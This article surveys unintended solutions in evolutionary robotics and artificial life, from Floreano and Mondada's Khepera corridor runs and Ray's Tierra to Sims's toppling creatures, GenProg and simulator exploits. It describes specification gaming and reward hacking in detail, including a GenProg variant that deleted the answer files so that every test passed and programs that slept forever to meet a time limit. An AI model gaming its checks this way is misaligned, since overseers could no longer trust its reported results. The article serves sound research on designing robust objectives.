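# Unintended solutions in evolutionary robotics and artificial life

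## How robots and digital organisms are evolved

In evolutionary robotics, researchers design robot controllers or bodies by repeated variation and selection instead of by hand. A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The experimenter decides how to score a robot's behaviour and generates a set of controllers at random. A computer then copies the higher-scoring ones with small random changes, tests the copies, and repeats the cycle for tens or thousands of generations. Researchers in the neighbouring field of artificial life apply the same principle to digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time or memory.

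Since about 1990, researchers in both fields have often obtained unintended solutions, which are results that selection favours but the experimenter neither expected nor asked for. Some worked better than the experimenter had thought possible, while others scored well without doing the task.

### Origins

Alan Turing discussed evolutionary search in 1950, and the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg imagined evolving robots in a 1984 thought experiment. Practical work began in the early 1990s. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, trace it to four groups. Researchers at the University of Southern California evolved controllers for a six-legged robot while a person watched and scored every trial. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, ran the whole process on a small wheeled robot. A group at the University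 of Sussex worked with a camera-equipped robot that hung from a gantry. Stefano Nolfi and colleagues, at the Italian National Research Council in Rome, proposed evolving controllers in simulation, then continuing for a few generations on the real robot if performance fell there.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), of the Sussex group, set out the fullest case for evolving robots in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*. They start from the way engineers divide a controller into parts, either by function (perception, planning, action) or by behaviour. Either way, the parts affect one another and the surroundings, and the designer has to foresee those effects. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. They argued that hand design becomes unworkable past a certain size. An evolutionary run needs only a score for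 the behaviour of the whole robot.

They also wanted the smallest possible building blocks, simple artificial neurons rather than commands in a high-level language, because designers bring their prejudices to the choice of larger parts. They held that the experimenter doesn't need to assume anything about how the robot will achieve a behaviour, as long as the score includes that behaviour directly or implicitly. Much of the later trouble comes from having to meet this condition.

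The hope of escaping human preconceptions went further in artificial life. The biologist Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) introduced Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Ray held that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its creator had not designed or anticipated, so for him a surprising result was a sign that the experiment had worked.

### One run on a Khepera robot

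The Lausanne group's robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across and 30 mm high that weighs 70 g and drives on two wheels. Eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects, six on one side of the body and two on the other. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998), in a survey also titled *Evolutionary Robotics*, attribute its popularity to its convenient size, ready availability and ease of programming. It could also withstand weeks of driving into walls, which is necessary for evolution on a real robot.

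Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, put a Khepera in a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide and tried to evolve a controller that would drive the robot around the loop without touching the walls. The run began with 80 genotypes. A genotype is the string of data that the computer copies and mutates, and uses to build a controller, a circuit or a body. Here each genotype held 20 numbers, one for each connection and threshold in a small neural network, initially drawn at random from between −0.5 and +0.5. The network had eight inputs, one for each sensor, and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The outputs also fed back into the network at the next step, so its response depended partly on what the robot had just been doing.

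*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015) lists four steps in evaluating a genotype: building the controller or body, placing the robot in its environment, letting it act for some time, and computing a score from what it did. In the corridor experiment, the computer loaded each network in turn and let the robot make 80 movements of 300 milliseconds each, for a trial of 24 seconds. It then drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the place where one controller stopped would not help or hinder the next.

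The score came from a fitness function, the automatic rule that decides which candidates the computer copies into the next generation. At each step the computer calculated

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

and it averaged the result over the trial. V is the average rotation speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between their speeds, and i the reading of the most active proximity sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second straight travel and the third distance from walls. A robot with V = 0.5, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. Because the factors multiply, a robot that spins on the spot at full speed gets almost nothing: its wheels turn fast but in opposite directions.

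After all 80 trials, the computer made a new generation. It copied genotypes with probability proportional to their rescaled scores, so weak controllers could still reproduce but seldom did. It then paired the copies at random. For one pair in ten, it cut both strings at the same point and exchanged the ends, an operation called crossover. Each number then had a one-in-five chance of mutation, a random change of up to 0.5 in either direction, which altered about four of the 20 numbers in a typical offspring. The 80 offspring replaced their parents, and the trials began again.

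In the early generations, the best robots moved forward at about 2 mm per second, and most of the others turned in circles. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove complete laps smoothly without hitting anything. Floreano and Mondada repeated the run many times and got the same outcome.

The winning controllers had two useful but unintended traits that the formula did not specify. The robots never went faster than 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80 and the formula rewarded speed. The sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at top speed the robot would have covered 2.4 cm between readings, too far for such a narrow corridor. The robots also came to drive with the six-sensor side leading in every run, although the body is round, the wheels turn equally well both ways, and the formula gives the same score for either direction. Those that drove the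 other way got stuck in corners and left few descendants.

### Selection by score and selection by replication

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares a fitness function to a horse breeder who chooses the fastest animals to mate. It contrasts this with selection that has no fitness function, where the organisms that reproduce most become more common.

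A later Lausanne experiment falls partway between the two. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada dropped the factor for straight travel, leaving Φ = V × (1 − i), and gave the Khepera a simulated battery that ran flat after 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. A black patch under a light in one corner of the arena recharged the battery instantly. The formula had no term for the patch, and a robot earned no points while standing on it. But a robot that recharged could live for up to 150 steps, which gave it longer to collect points. After 240 generations, the best controller kept the robot moving around the arena until about a tenth of the charge remained, then drove it back to the patch. Floreano and Mondada suggested going further by removing the fitness function and reproducing whichever robots lived longest.

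Ray had already done without a score in Tierra. The experiment started from a single hand-written program of 80 machine instructions that only copied itself. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, or about 750 copies of this ancestor, and the programs took turns receiving short slices of processor time. Occasional random flaws in execution and copying altered the instructions. Programs that left more descendants took up more of the memory, and Ray describes the ability to replicate in *Tierra* as the only clearly defined fitness criterion in the system. Selection is also implicit in Avida, a later platform of the same type, where programs that replicate faster are more likely to leave offspring, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015).

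Outside software copied the Khepera's genotypes, whereas a Tierran program carries its own copying routine, so mutations can change how it reproduces as well as what else it does. Ray argued that selection by a preset score could never be as inventive, because the organisms are not free to find their own ways of succeeding. However, an engineer who needs a robot to do a particular job can hardly give up the score. Human design also shaped Ray's world. Ray chose a set of only 32 instructions, because almost any mutation breaks a program in ordinary machine code, and acknowledged that the operating system and instruction set would determine how the organisms could interact.

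### Why most runs use simulation

The corridor experiment ran entirely on a real robot, which made it slow even with a simple task and a network of 20 numbers. Each controller needed a 24-second trial and 5 seconds of random driving. At that rate, a generation of 80 controllers takes 2,320 seconds, or about 39 minutes, and 100 generations take about 64 hours.

Harder tasks need longer trials and more generations. Nick Jakobi of Sussex, in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), evolved a Khepera controller for a T-shaped maze in simulation. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards the side where the light had been. Each new offspring called for three evaluations, its own and a fresh one for each parent, and every evaluation consisted of ten 15-second trials. With 100 offspring to a generation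 and about 1,000 generations, the total is

3 × 10 × 15 × 100 × 1,000 = 45,000,000 seconds,

or more than 17 months of uninterrupted driving on one real robot. The simulation took about four hours on a workstation of the time, some 3,000 times faster.

| Run | Population | Generations | One evaluation | Time taken | Time with real hardware throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, real robot | 80 | 100 | 24 s | about 64 hours | the same |
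| Return to charger, real robot with simulated battery | 100 | 240 | up to 57 s | 10 days | about 6 years |
| T-maze, simulated robot | 100 | about 1,000 | ten trials of 15 s | about 4 hours | over 17 months |

Evolving controllers on a real robot is slow, and Jakobi points out that somebody or something must also return the robot to its starting place, keep it powered and repair it when it breaks. Most of the projects that Meyer and colleagues review therefore evolved controllers in simulation first and then tried the best ones on a robot. In 2016, Silva and colleagues still described evolution in simulation as the usual practice.

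Floreano and Mondada objected to this compromise in their 1994 paper. They argued that a realistic simulator could occupy specialist programmers for months and cost more than a robot, and that no simulator includes every malfunction and worn part. Harvey and colleagues accepted simulation as necessary in the short term but doubted that it would work for more sophisticated robots. They advised checking the simulator against the real robot regularly, adding noise at every level, and varying the simulated surroundings so that a controller could not succeed by working in only one fixed world.

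### Three questions to ask of a result

At three points in this process, a high score can fail to reflect the result the experimenter wanted, and a different question applies to each.

Some fitness functions count only whether a robot completed its task, while others, like the corridor formula, reward particular ways of moving. Both are proxies for what the experimenter wants. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe evolving a stable gait by measuring how far a legged robot travels before it falls. This measure is sensible as long as stable walking is the best way for that robot to cover distance. Even a small change to a fitness function can make it a worse proxy. The charger experiment dropped the factor for straight travel, and Floreano and Mondada noted that a robot could then earn a reasonable score by spinning in open space.

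Jakobi observes that a simulator represents only some features of reality, and those inexactly. Its programmer has to fill the gaps with arbitrary values. A controller that comes to depend on those values may score perfectly in the simulator and fail on the robot. This is one cause of what roboticists call the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on real hardware.

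**Did the test conditions match the conditions of use?** A controller can fail in new conditions even if its score was sound and it evolved without a simulator. In 1994 the Sussex group used its gantry robot to evolve controllers that steered towards a white triangle and away from a white square. The run took about 36 hours in the real arena. Under a limited range of lighting the controllers succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, a figure Jakobi got from Phil Husbands, a member of the group. They failed when the laboratory blinds were opened by day or the overhead lights were set differently, and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. The corridor controllers coped much better with changed conditions. Floreano and Mondada tried several of them in full sunlight, among objects of new shapes, colours and textures, and on other Khepera bodies, and the robots still touched nothing.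 Goal misgeneralization also belongs under this question. It occurs when a system trained on a correct score stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal.

An unintended solution can fail on several counts or on none. The Khepera's tendency to drive with its six sensors in front served the purpose of the score, arose on a real robot, and carried over to new surroundings. The questions fit digital organisms less neatly. Where replication alone decides what survives, the first question becomes whether the programs that replicate best are also the ones the experimenter hoped to see. The second becomes whether the software works as its programmer intended, since a Tierran program has no outside world for its virtual computer to misrepresent.

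## Reports of high scores without the intended behaviour

### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures in simulated three-dimensional worlds. Each creature had a body of jointed rectangular blocks and a controller that applied forces at the joints. The genotype described both, so body and controller evolved together. A population typically had 300 creatures, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. In each generation, the best fifth survived and their offspring replaced the rest.

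Sims hoped that his creatures would move across land using limbs or snakelike motions. He scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, whose collection includes Sims's own account, report that the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

A simple calculation shows why this paid. Take a uniform rigid column of height h that stands on ground rough enough to hold its foot in place. Its centre of mass starts directly above the foot. When the column has toppled and lies flat, the centre of mass is h/2 to one side. If the column then stays still for the rest of the ten seconds, its mean speed is

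(h/2) / 10 = h/20.

A column 2 m tall scores 0.1 m per second, and one 10 m tall scores 0.5 m per second, in proportion to height. The column needs no limbs, sensors or controller, and a mutation that lengthens one block is enough to raise its score.

Sims looked at the most successful creatures from each run, in which a fall is easy to recognise. His web page about the work, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating. To stop creatures from gaining speed by falling, Sims let each one collapse before scoring began, running the simulation without joint forces or ground friction until its centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height. Without friction the ground can't push a creature sideways, so the collapse gives it no forward speed. With this precaution Sims obtained creatures that shuffled, crawled on leg-like appendages, hopped,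 or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

The falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics, whereas some of Sims's swimmers and jumpers exploited errors in it. The falling creatures are an example of specification gaming, which means scoring highly on the stated measure without producing the intended result. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this is usually called reward hacking.

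### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to build on Sims's work and tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. The score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the creatures did jump, and these were about 15 cm tall and rose about 7 cm off the ground. But a few runs produced a tall tower that never moved.

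The score depended on how high a creature's centre of gravity reached, so it counted body height as well as jumping. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises it to 14.5 cm. A 30 cm tower scores higher without moving, because its centre of gravity is already at 15 cm.

Krcah therefore stopped measuring the centre of gravity. The new score was the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block stayed where it was. In the next experiments, some creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. Krcah then watched them move and saw that they were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, a creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. The foot was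 the block being measured, and a pole that turns upside down can lift its foot by almost its own length, so taller creatures again scored higher.

Lehman and colleagues don't say how Krcah closed this second loophole. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the computer recalculates at every moment which part is lowest, a creature standing on its head scores nothing. Krcah's version chose the block once, at the start, so the measure worked only for creatures that stayed upright.

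### Program repairs that passed the tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg deletes, copies and rearranges pieces of the code at random and scores each variant by the tests it passes. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who developed GenProg, write in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that relying only on tests was controversial at the time but let GenProg work on ordinary software that has no formal specification.

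When the MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the automated repair tool GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bath as told and then points out that nobody mentioned washing.

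In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers inspected these programs by hand and found them still broken. One variant had deleted the files of correct answers, and without them the test code gave full marks to every variant.

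The researchers also limited how much processor time a variant could use, because a random change can easily create an endless loop. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation. Weimer also describes a case in which two pieces of testing software interpreted a program's exit status differently, and GenProg produced a program that always crashed but was recorded as passing.

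Weimer's earliest example involved a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, the kind a browser uses to submit a form. The five tests covered requests for pages and similar functions, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. More tests also improved the result for the sorting program. Weimer advised anyone who writes tests for automated repair to ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

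Lehman and colleagues conclude that in all the GenProg cases they describe, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviours eventually produced improved programs. The evidence from larger programs, where GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, is much less encouraging. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches (GenProg's changes to the code) in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the original test inputs. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, the conventional signal for success. GenProg had a correct patch for just 2 of the 105 defects, although Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 as deliberate changes to the software rather than faults.

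Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on every case where it had produced a wrong patch. This time GenProg found no patches. The researchers suggest that the changes GenProg can make may not include a correct repair for these defects, or that its search may be too inefficient to find one. By contrast, Sims's creatures could still evolve to crawl once they could no longer score by falling.

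Some patches that remove a function are acceptable. Le Goues and colleagues describe a repair to OpenLDAP, a program that serves directory information, which stopped a denial-of-service attack by deleting a faulty loop. The program could then no longer accept request tags above 127, but it defines only 30 tags, so in practice it behaved exactly as it would have with the human repair. In another trial, they repaired a security hole in a web server's text-replacement function and checked the repairs against 12,000 past requests to the affected software. A repair might close the hole but disable single-character replacements. Even so, the share of responses that differed by a single byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that such a repair may be acceptable when the hole is severe and no programmer is available. Qi and colleagues, however, found patches that removed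 features people wanted and others that opened new security holes. Passing a test doesn't show which of these outcomes a patch has produced, and whether an outcome is acceptable depends on how people use the software.

### A lens and a geological survey

Some measures leave out a requirement that specialists find too obvious to write down. Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. A different kind of optimisation program had already found two families of designs that seemed likely to be the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

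Marc Schoenauer took part in a project to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The program proposed layouts of the rock and scored them by a standard criterion in geology, based on how well the waves lined up. Several layouts scored very highly, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the expert said nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept as a solution.

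The geological criterion was in regular use and had presumably worked well enough on layouts that geologists had drawn themselves. It had never had to exclude piles of random polyhedra, because geologists don't draw them, but an evolutionary search freely produces such things. Lehman and colleagues report no revised measure in either case, though they note that an absurd result can lead specialists to state their unspoken assumptions. Writing a formula for what makes a rock formation look natural is harder than adding a limit on lens thickness, which is easy once somebody has seen the need for it.

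### An accidental pattern in a learning experiment

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge when it learns a new task. They let the networks' connections change with experience so that each network could learn during its lifetime. They presented each network with a series of objects several times. Networks received a reward for eating nutritious objects and a punishment for eating poisonous ones. In every generation the researchers randomly reassigned which objects were nutritious, so evolution could not build the answers into a network and each one had to learn them.

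Some networks scored very well, but the researchers found that they had almost no connections or internal neurons. The networks did not use most of their sensor input, including the information they would have needed to tell objects apart. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour.

The networks scored well because food and poison always alternated, so they didn't need to recognise any object. A network only had to predict the opposite of its most recent reward, which made it eat every other item. With ten objects, a network that learns as intended must store ten facts, one for each object, and recognise each object when it returns. An alternating network stores only one fact and makes no mistakes once it is in step with the sequence. If the same objects arrive in random order, half of them poisonous, it is right only about half the time.

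This case differs from the others because the score counted what it was supposed to count. The networks did eat the food and leave the poison, whereas Sims's columns did not walk during the trial and GenProg's sorting program did not sort during the test. A heavier penalty for eating poison would not have helped, since the alternating networks already avoided it. The fault was in the trial conditions, where the order contained a regularity that the researchers had not noticed and that made learning unnecessary. They fixed this by randomising the order, without changing the score.

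The score in the feeding task arguably failed as a measure of learning, just as ground velocity failed as a measure of walking. The kind of repair doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Sims also kept the velocity measure and changed how the trial began. But anyone watching a single trial of a falling creature could see that it was not walking, whereas to find out that the network was not learning, the researchers had to look inside it or test it on a different sequence.

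### Why loopholes are often easier to find than the task

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome. Many more genotypes may be able to exploit a loophole than to produce the intended solution, and the loophole may require fewer things to go right at once.

Program repair offers the best evidence of how many high-scoring solutions are wrong, because researchers can test large sets of candidate patches and count those that pass. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied 69 of the defects in GenProg's benchmark using two other repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which apply a fixed list of edits to suspect lines of code. For 45 of the defects, none of the available edits gave a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, there was at most one correct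 patch in any version of the search, and no defect had more than four. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. They were only tens of times as common for the PHP language interpreter, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the set.

If r wrong patches pass for every correct one, and a system tries patches in random order and stops at the first that passes, the chance that it stops at a correct one is

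1 / (1 + r).

The chance is about 5 per cent with r = 20, 0.5 per cent with r = 200, and 0.1 per cent with r = 1,000. SPR and Prophet did far better because they don't try patches at random, but use information that was not in the tests. SPR follows hand-written rules about which edits are most promising, and Prophet uses patterns learned from successful human patches. In the standard version of the search, which contained correct patches for 19 defects, the first patch to pass was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet.

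Long and Rinard also found that allowing a wider choice of edits often led the systems to find fewer correct patches. The wider choice put correct patches for more defects within reach, but it also meant more candidates to test and more wrong patches that passed the tests before a correct one was found. This casts doubt on the hope, common in early evolutionary robotics, that a search with fewer human restrictions would find better designs, because such a search may include better designs but be less likely to stop at one.

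An evolutionary search normally builds on partial success, but GenProg had little to build on. Most of the defects in its benchmark caused only one test to fail, so no intermediate score could guide the search towards a repair. Qi and colleagues note that a genetic search can then easily become a random one, which tends to stop at the most common kind of passing patch. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could do little except remove functions. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3, compared with 2 for GenProg.

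The deletions also show that exploiting a loophole may take few changes. One edit can disable a faulty function, while a proper repair usually has to change the program's logic or add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each useful feature appears in one variant out of 100, independently of the others. A solution that needs one feature then appears about once in 100 variants, while one that needs three, and scores nothing until it has them all, appears about once in a million.

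Walking is slightly less demanding, because a creature that shuffles badly still scores something. But falling also gives partial scores, and it requires less coordination. A slightly taller column scores slightly more, so selection can increase the height step by step, whereas a gait needs limbs, joints and well-timed forces that work together. Early gaits also have to compete with the columns. By the formula above, a 2 m column scores 0.1 m per second. A creature that has just begun to shuffle at 0.05 m per second scores half as much, and if only the best fifth of the population survive, it may leave no descendants. The loophole can therefore prevent the intended behaviour from evolving even when that behaviour would eventually score higher.

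Long and Rinard's counts apply to patches, and Lehman and colleagues give no comparable figures for creatures or neural networks. Searches also do not always find loopholes first. Krcah's motionless towers appeared only occasionally among creatures that jumped, and several generations passed before a GenProg variant deleted the answer files.

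## Reports of exploited faults in simulators and software

In a simulator exploit, a high score depends on an error in the simulated physics or the surrounding software. The score may measure exactly what the experimenter wanted, such as swimming speed, but the simulated body reaches that speed in a way no real body could. A better scoring formula seldom helps, so the simulator itself needs repair.

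### How a small numerical error became a way of swimming

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps. When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, his simulator first used Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors let them move through the water at unrealistic speeds.

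A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and w its frequency, so that its acceleration is −w²x. After one time step dt, Euler's method gives

new x = x + v dt
new v = v − w²x dt

The energy per unit of mass is (v² + w²x²)/2. Putting the new values into this formula makes the cross terms cancel, and the energy comes out multiplied by

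1 + (w dt)²

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever.

| Frequency w (per second) | Time step dt (seconds) | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied in one simulated second by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.0004 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 50.5 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 7.3 |
| 28.3 | 0.005 | 1.02 | 52.7 |

At the slow frequency, the spring gains 4 per cent in a second, which the drag of the water would easily mask. If drag removes 1 per cent of the energy at every step and the time step is 0.01 seconds, the error outweighs the drag only at frequencies above about 10 per second. A mutation that raises a fin's frequency just above this threshold makes the creature swim slightly faster, so it leaves more offspring, some of which have fins that twitch faster still. Because the error grows with the square of the frequency, each further increase adds more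 energy than the last.

A shorter time step reduces the error but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it. In the last row of the table, the step is half as long, but a creature can recover the whole gain by twitching 1.4 times as fast. Sims also changed the integration method. The simulator he described in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg procedure, which estimates the error of each step and adjusts the step's length accordingly.

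### Bodies that overlap

Simulated objects can overlap in ways that solid objects can't, so a simulator needs code to detect and handle collisions. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in that code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air, which gave it a very high score for jumping. Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched this fault too, and that the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

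Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots whose bodies consisted of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and so got a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. When the simulator did detect the overlap, it pushed the cells out, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

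A cell moving down at 0.5 m per second can sink 0.5 mm into the ground in a one-millisecond time step, and 5 mm in a ten-millisecond step. If the simulated ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can supply a hundred times as much energy. A mutation in one of Cheney's robots could change the time step, and with it the accuracy of the physics, whereas the time step for Sims's creatures was fixed in advance. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, changed how the time step was calculated, and increased the damping where a robot touched the ground.

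William Punch and a group of physicists used a computer to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. Each arrangement was scored by its energy, as estimated by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms on a single point. A buckyball of 60 atoms has 90 bonds between neighbours, but 60 atoms on one point form 1,770 pairs at zero distance. If a model wrongly assigns a low energy to such a pair, the overlapping atoms will score better than any realistic molecule. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found another low-energy result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

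Lehman and colleagues class the carbon case as a badly specified fitness function because the energy model itself provided the score, but it could equally count as a simulator exploit. Like the geological criterion, the model was used to score arrangements that no specialist would have proposed.

In the video game *NERO*, released in 2005, players train robot soldiers that evolve during play, and can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. The wiggle relied on a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine. Once the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

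### Numbers too large for the program

In 1997 Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, tried to evolve a program that would brake landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program controls the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) says the program must stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg, arriving at 30 to 100 m per second, within 335 m. It must not slow the pilot at more than 2.8 g or overload the cable or the aircraft. Each fault adds a penalty, and a perfect score is zero.

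Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot and gave the program a perfect score.

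A check on energy would have exposed this. The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's specification carries 8.81 × 10⁷ joules, so stopping it within 335 m takes an average force of at least

8.81 × 10⁷ / 335 ≈ 263,000 newtons.

Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt corrected the calculation. Feldt's 1998 results suggest that suspicion of the early scores was justified. They cover 80 programs, each the best from a run of 200 generations. Even the most successful program failed on 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300.

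In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that gave the coordinates of its moves through units with an exponential output, where raising the input from 5 to 12 raises the output from about 148 to about 163,000. The network evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

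A program that stores every square of a board 100,000 squares on each side needs ten billion entries. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have been safe, but Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix. The bug was in the opponents' code, and the network's play was within the tournament rules.

The old Atari game *Q\*bert* raises a similar difficulty. Researchers use Atari games to compare learning methods, and the aim is simply to score as many points as possible. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a neural network on the game with a simple evolutionary algorithm, which found two bugs:

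- The player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but did not deduct a life, so the player could repeat the trick until the trial reached its limit of 100,000 frames. People already knew of this bug.
- After a particular sequence of moves, the player completed the first level but the game did not go on to the second. The platforms blinked and the points kept coming. The highest score on record rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's own counter stops at 99,999 and had to start again several times.

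The second bug was new even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. Lehman and colleagues do not report a fix for either bug. Fixing them would have changed the game on which other researchers had measured their methods. The result is a valid test of the network's ability to score points, but it is little evidence of whether the network could play the game as its designers intended.

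### Evolution as a software tester

Each of these searches also uncovered a real bug, sometimes one that people had missed for years. Sims thought this was an amusing way to debug a physical model, though not necessarily the most practical one. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt also used 400 evolved brake programs to examine the requirements. None of the programs overloaded the cable, so a weaker and cheaper one might do. Some programs slowed light aircraft gently but let heavy ones run too far, and others did the reverse, so the customer might have to decide which requirement mattered more.

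Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), describes a tool that evolves tests instead of programs. It looks for tests that reveal unfamiliar behaviour and shows them to the programmer, who judges whether the behaviour is correct. In a case study, the tests revealed faults in both a program and its specification.

Evolutionary testing usually scores each input by how close it comes to causing a failure. If a program must never allow a force above 360,000 newtons, for example, an input that produces 350,000 scores better than one that produces 200,000, so selection can work towards an input that breaks the rule. Testers want the search to find bugs, which would delay an experimenter trying to evolve a robot.

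Lehman and colleagues say that later researchers recognised Feldt's studies as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies such searches to programming problems. The field had other origins besides the brake work. Feldt's thesis cites a 1996 study by Jones and colleagues, who had already used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that exercised every branch of a program. It also describes work by Tracey and colleagues, who searched a real safety-critical system for inputs that would trigger errors.

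Researchers have since applied automatic testing to physics engines, the software that calculates motion and contact in games and robot simulators. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) describes one such tool, PHYFU, which makes small changes to the inputs of a physics engine and looks for results that violate physical laws.

### Faults in current robot simulators

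Present-day simulators have much better physics than Sims's first one, but they still approximate contact. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies (trained controllers) that exploit overlapping objects, false impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide. The errors a search can exploit depend on settings such as the time step, collision shapes and solver precision. Cheney's vibrating robots exploited simulator errors in the same way, although the survey describes this as a general hazard.

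In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one such fault. In the RoboTwin benchmark, a simulated robot would put a can correctly into a basket, and the can would then shoot out. In one episode, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m per second in a single time step, with no part of the robot touching it. They traced the problem to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. A fixed threshold in its collision code caused it to mishandle small pieces of the basket's thin wall and report an overlap with the can where there was none.

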